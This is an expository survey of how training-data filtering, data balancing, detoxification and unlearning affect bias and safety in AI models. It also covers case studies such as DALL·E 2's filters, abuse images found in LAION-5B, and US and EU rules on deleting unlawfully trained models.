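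When a prompt presented both tweets of a pair together, as an employer comparing applicants might, the bias mostly grew. For DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, $d$ rose by 52% on average. Naming the dialects in these side-by-side prompts increased the bias further in two of the models. Kondapally and colleagues see this as a conflict with Hofmann's results, but Hofmann's direct questions named a racial group rather than a dialect. Post-training may have reduced biased answers only when a prompt mentions race.

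They then tried to correct Llama by fine-tuning it to give each dialect tweet the rating it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, fine-tuning reduced $d$ for about half of the traits and increased it for several others. In side-by-side comparisons, results improved for four traits and worsened for eight. Simply telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but its effect varied a lot between runs.

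### Filters that remove minorities' writing

Filters that remove offensive text from training data have biases of their own. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Its creators had discarded every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues recreated the collection without this step and used a classifier to estimate the dialect of each page. The word list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

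Only about 31% of the removed pages belonged to mainly sexual topics. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

The dialect figures are inexact. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to check texts that the same classifier had labeled as African American English, and the speakers found recognizable features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. But the general finding still holds. The paper's counts imply that the word list removed about 37% of the pages labeled as African American English, compared with 8% of all pages. Every grammatical feature of the dialect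 that the researchers tracked also became rarer.

Newer filters use trained models instead of word lists but have much the same problem. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English typical of white Americans. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar pages tend to favor text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. None of these audits compared a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data, so they don't measure how much worse filtering makes a model.

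Correcting a finished model can do the same kind of damage. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods intended to make GPT-2's output less toxic. One fine-tuned the model on harmless comments, and the others changed how it generated or selected text. One steering method multiplied the model's perplexity (lower is better) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority using words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

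Stronger correction widened the gap between GPT-2's perplexity on African American English and on white-aligned English. Perplexity on African American English was about three times as high before treatment and nearly 400 times as high at the strongest setting of another method. That setting is extreme, but human raters also found that the treated models wrote worse continuations of prompts in African American English, often changing the subject.

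Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labeled comments that all four methods used. Raters unfamiliar with the dialect often mark comments written in it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments name the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. It will therefore make the same mistakes whether a developer uses it to filter training data or to repair a trained model.

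### Whether bias carries over to later tasks

If unequal results came mainly from a pretrained model's associations, correcting the associations once would help everybody who later built on the model. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from a dataset of more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each occupation $y$, they calculated

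$$\mathrm{ratio}_y = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{y,\,\text{she/her}}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{y,\,\text{he/him}}}$$

where TPR is the share of people in that occupation whom the model identifies correctly. For surgeons, the model was 1.3 times as likely to be right about the men, so the ratio was about 0.77.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers applied a debiasing method that weakened RoBERTa's associations between pronouns and occupations, but the gap for surgeons stayed the same. A version that had random starting weights instead of pretrained ones showed almost the same pattern across occupations after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.93). The fine-tuning data was a much stronger predictor than the pretrained associations. A 10% rise in the share of women's biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio, while a large change in the pretrained association was associated with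 a change of only 0.5%.

Balancing the fine-tuning data hardly changed the pretrained model's gaps when Steed and colleagues tried it. They found the same problem in detecting toxic comments. Removing every comment that mentioned an identity such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data reduced the bias only in a model without pretraining. The pretrained model labeled the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because it had learned how people use the word as an insult online. Pretraining and fine-tuning can each supply the same bias, so cleaning up the data for only one of them may achieve little. Skipping pretraining is not realistic either, since it lowered accuracy on the toxicity task from 94.3% to 67.4%.

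Other results give more support to early correction. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a model to reduce bias, then fine-tuned it again on another task without that goal. Steed and colleagues cite this as evidence that the first step can reduce bias in later tasks. Many people now adapt models with instructions in a prompt, so no second dataset overrides what the model learned before. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* reports that the original biases do matter for models adapted this way, in contrast to the earlier results.

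When a task has right answers and the groups are known, a developer can also adjust the decision rule after training, as the fairness theorems describe. This would narrow the gap for surgeons without changing what the model associates with women.

### Balanced data, early or late

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested timing directly by training more than 150 versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias is an overall preference for one group, such as rating "man" as a better label than "woman" for a photograph with nobody in it. Association bias links a group to something else, such as an occupation. For a group $s$ and an occupation $y$, it is

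$$\big\lvert P(y \mid s = 1) - P(y \mid s = 0) \big\rvert$$

and the researchers define it in the data and in the model in the same way. If 6% of the men in a set of pictures are pilots and 1% of the women are, the association bias for pilots is 5 percentage points.

The balanced training data left out about 10% of the original examples, chosen so that men and women appeared equally often in the rest and occupation no longer correlated with gender. Each model in the timing tests was trained on a billion image-caption pairs. Some models used only original or only balanced data, and others switched from one to the other after 10% or 90% of training.

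Representation bias depended mainly on the data used at the end of training. Balanced data in the final 10% of training largely removed it, and original data in the final 10% largely brought it back. Association bias changed gradually with the total amount of balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A late correction therefore works well for an overall preference but much less well for stereotypes about occupations. Even the late correction here used 100 million pairs, far more than most fine-tuning. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

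Balancing the data throughout training still left a good deal of bias. In a newer type of model trained on 10 billion examples, the researchers showed the model one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation. For the most biased occupation, the gap between how often it chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third. With balancing, this model's scores on general image tests rose slightly. In the earlier models, balancing had improved image classification but made them worse at finding the right caption for a picture, because it had removed many pictures of people.

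Bias survives partly because a model can learn it indirectly, through a third concept. A model may link pilots to men because cockpits look like machines and other pictures link machines to men. The researchers tried to break these indirect links too, by balancing gender against items such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced representation bias but made association bias worse, probably because the data could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

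### Why bias has no forget set

The forget set for a leaked phone number is every document that contains the number, but a stereotype has no obvious forget set because it is a difference between frequencies that many different sets of documents could account for.

C4 gives a concrete example. Dodge and colleagues found that a question-answering model built on this corpus favored Jewish people over Arab people when it had to guess, for instance, which of two women was a bad driver. They then counted the positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned either group. Near "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive. Near "Arab", 65.7% of about 1.2 million were, which leaves some 412,000 negative ones. To raise the share near "Arab" to 73.2% by deletion, a developer would have to remove

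$$412{,}000 - 788{,}000 \times \frac{0.268}{0.732} \approx 123{,}000$$

negative words, where 788,000 is the number of positive ones. Any 123,000 of the 412,000 would do. Many of them probably come from accurate reports about wars. The developer could get the same percentage by adding about 336,000 positive words near "Arab", or could close the gap by deleting positive words near "Jewish". Each choice would produce a different model, and nothing about the harm itself makes one of them correct. The usual standard for unlearning, a model retrained without the forget set, therefore gives no target to aim for. Dodge and colleagues also had only a correlation between the word counts and the model's answers, so matching the percentages might not make the model fair.

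The balancing algorithm that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used reflects this. It gives every example a weight $q$ between 0 and 1 instead of labeling some examples as harmful, and it looks for weights that satisfy

$$\big\lvert \mathbb{E}[\,q\,(s - \pi)\,y\,] \big\rvert \le \epsilon$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the picture shows a woman, $y$ is 1 if it shows a nurse, $\pi$ is the share of women that the developer wants, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. A picture of a female nurse may get a low weight only because the data has many others like it, and the same picture could stay if the data had more pictures of male nurses. Choosing exactly which examples to keep is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers let each weight take any value from 0 to 1 and used it as the probability of keeping that example.

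Some prejudice comes from documents that a developer could identify. Hofmann and colleagues mention web pages that mock African American English by imitating it, and removing those might help. But a filter would have to distinguish the parody from the real dialect, and audits of C4 suggest that current filters would remove a lot of both.

Developers also have to choose the target $\pi$. Half of the nurses in the training pictures could be women, or the share could match the workforce, where most nurses are women. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave the target open because the right one depends on how people will use the model. A developer who balances the data before pretraining has to choose one target for every later use, whereas one who corrects a particular application can choose a target for it.

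## What developers and regulators have done with real systems

Most of the experiments described so far compared models that differed only in their data or in a later repair. Companies rarely publish such comparisons for their products, so records of real systems tend to show what was removed but not what effect the removal had. OpenAI's account of an early image generator is an exception. It reports that filtering had the side effect of making a social bias worse.

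### OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 (2022) on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed sexual and violent pictures before training. The team preferred to remove some acceptable pictures rather than miss sexual or violent ones, because teaching the model something new later would be much easier than making it forget.

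OpenAI's team started with a few hundred examples of each category and improved its classifiers by having people label pictures the classifiers were likely to get wrong. To reduce false alarms, people checked pictures that a classifier had flagged. To find misses, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifiers on different parts of the labeled data, noted which unwanted pictures they tended to overlook, and searched the unlabeled collection for similar ones. The final filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not break OpenAI's rules.

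The team then used the same settings to train two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the filtered pictures and one on all of them. The filtered version generally produced less explicit content when prompted for it, although OpenAI gives no figures. It was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, while the filtered version drew almost only men.

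OpenAI suggests two causes. The original dataset may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, about the next model, also mentions both. In the captions, "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" only 6%, which supported the idea that the filters had removed more pictures of women.

If "woman" and "man" had been equally common at first, the share of "woman" in their combined total would have fallen from 50% to about 48%, a small shift compared with the change in the pictures of CEOs. The filters may have removed many more images of women in some settings than in others, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance, but word counts for the whole dataset can't show which.

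To correct the imbalance, the team gave more weight to the kinds of picture that the filters had made rarer. They trained another classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each, and set the weight to

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that a picture came from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the picture counts four times in training. The team deliberately kept this classifier weak because a strong one might have learned the filters' exact rule instead of the broad categories that the filters had made less common.

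After weighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. The team also fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the weights, which made it behave much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples they had found. So a late correction can undo at least some of the damage from an early filter. But the method is meant only to restore the original balance, and the original model already tended to depict CEOs as men.

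OpenAI made a similar comparison for memorization. An internal predecessor of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training pictures. The team generated pictures from 50,000 training captions and found a few hundred copies. Nearly all were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the dataset, such as the same clock face showing different times.

The team sorted similar pictures into 1,024 clusters and looked for duplicates only within each cluster, because comparing every picture with every other would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of checks. In a test, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs, and repeating the search with five different sets of clusters found 97%. Removing the duplicates took out almost a quarter of the dataset, yet human raters slightly preferred the model trained on what was left. When the team reran the 50,000-caption test on this new model, they found no copies. If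 it had still copied a picture for even one caption in 17,000, they would very probably have seen at least one copy.

These comparisons are good evidence that the data caused the differences. They don't show how much the filters contributed to the safety of DALL·E 2 as a product, because OpenAI kept the weights private and had other protections against forbidden pictures.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

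LAION, a nonprofit, took a more open approach by publishing LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion web links to pictures, with captions. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, trained it on parts of this dataset. LAION had filtered the list for illegal content before releasing it.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, checked how well that had worked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images, and used classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find abuse images not yet on any list. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008.

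The confirmed images made up about one in 5.8 million links. Even one confirmed image would prove that LAION's filters had not caught everything, so this conclusion does not require a control group.

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. But anybody could have downloaded it before then, and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that an open dataset is hard to clean or recall when no central authority hosts the data.

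LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. Child protection organizations in Britain and Canada had supplied about 16 million fingerprints of suspected abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION had recorded fingerprints of its own pictures in early 2023 as a defense against poisoning, after Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could swap the content behind a link. This let LAION check for matches without opening any suspect links.

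The matching removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported. LAION calls this an upper bound on the number of links that might still lead to abuse images known to its partners, and estimates that more than half were already dead. The bound is less informative about models that had already been trained, since links that were dead in 2024 may have worked when developers downloaded the images. It also excludes images that no organization had yet identified.

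Fingerprints can't catch new images, so LAION also automatically scored pictures from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to be unsafe. For one version of the new dataset, it removed pictures that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in their text. This removed about 65 million entries, or 1.121% of the original list. For a stricter version, it lowered the cutoff to 0.45 to remove most adult content too, which brought the total removed to 176 million entries, or 3.044%.

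Even the first version discarded about 29,000 entries for every link that matched a known fingerprint. Some of the discarded entries may have been abuse images that nobody had reported, but most were probably harmless or legal. Filtering by score can also miss abuse images. LAION gives 0.95 as the lowest score among the matches, but in its own log it mentions 92 of Thiel's samples that scored lower. LAION concluded that current filters are not reliable enough on their own and recommended that anyone building a dataset from the web also use fingerprints from child protection organizations.

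The broad removal also lets anyone with an old copy delete the illegal links without learning which ones they are. They can delete every entry that is missing from the new list, and the illegal links are hidden among tens of millions of others.

### The models already trained on it

Cleaning the list did not change existing models. Thiel's report recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). In a passage that 404 Media quotes, the report explains that a model can produce abuse images by combining what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sexual activity. Thiel did not claim that the abuse images in the training data were the main reason these models could produce such material, but they probably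 had some influence, especially when repeated copies of an image reinforced the likeness of a particular victim.

Measuring that influence would require training the same model with and without the images, which nobody has reported doing. It is also unclear how many of the images reached any given model. According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training. To check this, outsiders would need a list of the images the company kept.

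If Thiel's explanation is right, removing 2,236 links would not prevent a new model from producing abuse images. The stricter version of Re-LAION-5B might help more, because a model trained without most adult content would have less to combine.

An older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, until late August 2024. Thiel's team had called it the most popular model for generating explicit images. Runway, a company that had helped develop it, removed it a few days after a researcher at Berkeley asked why it was still available. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as saying it had planned to retire models it no longer maintained. The removal made the model harder to find but did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

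People can also add the missing ability themselves. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images.

### American orders to delete models

Regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy a model because of the data used to build it, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected Facebook users' data illegally. The order, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), covered any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from that data.

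The FTC used similar wording in 2021 against Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app. According to the FTC, the company told users that it would apply facial recognition only if they turned the feature on, but switched it on automatically for most of them. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models it had built with its users' photos. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel recount that one FTC commissioner called this "an important course correction", because earlier settlements had let companies keep technology that got much of its value from improperly obtained data.

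Deleting the whole model avoids the technical problems of unlearning, such as finding where the weights store a person's face and testing whether an attack can recover it. Deletion also takes away some of what the company gained from the data, which making the model refuse certain questions would not do.

But the cost of such an order depends more on the model than on the harm. If regulators applied "in whole or in part" literally to a language model, they could order its deletion over one improperly obtained document among billions, and the developer would have to repeat the whole training run. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal study, regulators and litigants have nevertheless tried to extend the remedy beyond its original use against unlawfully collected data.

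The FTC has recently become more reluctant to require companies to delete data and algorithms. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that deletion was common in privacy settlements under the agency's previous chair, Lina Khan. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called it one of "the more extreme measures", though still an option.

On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group that did not require deletion. OkCupid had given nearly 3 million user photos to another company in 2014. The FTC alleged that sharing the photos broke the site's privacy promises and that OkCupid and Match then tried to conceal it. The settlement prohibits both companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require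 deletion either.

Clarifai, the company that received the photos, deleted them anyway, along with the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the data, and told a member of Congress nine days later that it had deleted the models. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai had obtained the photos almost 12 years earlier, and it did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, so it is hard to judge how much the deletion achieved.

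The FTC still orders companies to delete data in some cases. In June 2026 it required an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed the records of more than 10 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). The agency did not accept unlearning in place of deleting a model in any of these 2026 cases. Everalbum had to destroy its models, and the OkCupid settlement left the matter to Clarifai.

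### European rules on unlawfully trained models

European regulators have more options when a company has trained a model on unlawfully processed personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which tries to keep enforcement of EU data protection law consistent between countries, set them out in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024, in response to questions from the Irish regulator.

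A national regulator can fine the company, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The measure must be proportionate, so the regulator should consider the seriousness of the violation, the amount of personal data, the risk to the people concerned, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider how the company could correct the problem. The EDPB gives retraining as an example.

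The EDPB gives unlearning a different role, as one of several extra measures for companies that rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis for using personal data without consent. A company can use this basis only if people's rights don't outweigh its interest, and extra protections can help it meet that test. For instance, people could report that a model had reproduced their data, which would let the company recreate the problem and test unlearning methods on it. The company could also use techniques after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". "Attempt" seems accurate, because attackers have often recovered facts that models had supposedly forgotten.

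Many of the EDPB's other suggestions are preventive. A company could replace names and email addresses with invented ones, skip websites that object to data collection, or leave out sources that might put particular people in danger. It could also wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object while deletion is still easy. The waiting period can't help someone whose reason for deletion arises years later.

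Unlearning could still matter under another part of the opinion. If a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, and can show that running it no longer involves personal data, the EDPB considers that data protection law would not apply to the model's later use. The earlier violation would not make that use unlawful, though a regulator could still punish the violation.

For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting training subjects' personal data from it and the chance of getting that data through queries must both be insignificant, given all the means that the company "or another person" is reasonably likely to use. Testing the model with ordinary questions would not be enough. Keeping the weights private might not be enough either, if the company itself could reasonably be expected to use them to recover the data. This standard would probably be hard to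 meet with current unlearning methods for facts learned in pretraining.

Regulators are supposed to judge a company's claim that its model is anonymous from the company's documents, including records of how it limited the personal data it collected and how well the model resisted attacks. Thudi and colleagues likewise argue that an auditor has to check the procedure. A company that deploys somebody else's model also has to check, to an appropriate degree, that the developer didn't process personal data unlawfully.

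Courts have rarely tested these rules. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several violations, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. Because the penalty was a fine, the case is not an example of a regulator or court accepting unlearning in place of deletion.

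Research on unlearning may also be poorly matched to the law. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) notes that few unlearning papers consider what the regulation requires. The regulation gives people a right to correct false information as well as a right to erase it. To honor a correction, a model has to replace the old answer with the new one, and a test of forgetting alone would not check whether the model gives the new answer.

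### What developers disclose

Developers of the most capable models now treat filtering training data as a standard safeguard. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, lists it with unlearning and distillation as ways to keep a model from having dangerous abilities. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by Duan and colleagues, lists it as one of five current practices at leading developers, along with post-training, monitoring, access controls, and testing before release.

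It is much harder to find out how well any developer's filter works. Casper and colleagues observe that model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models, often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much computation this took. They also cite Wallace and colleagues (2025), who found that a filter was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues take the contrast with other groups' better results as a sign that success may depend on the details of the filter, which model cards tend to omit.

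Some open projects disclose more, including Olmo 3 and the biology models Evo 2 and ESM3-open. But even a detailed description of a filter is a poor substitute for a comparison between models. A model card with only classifier scores would not have shown that Anthropic's two-step filter failed.
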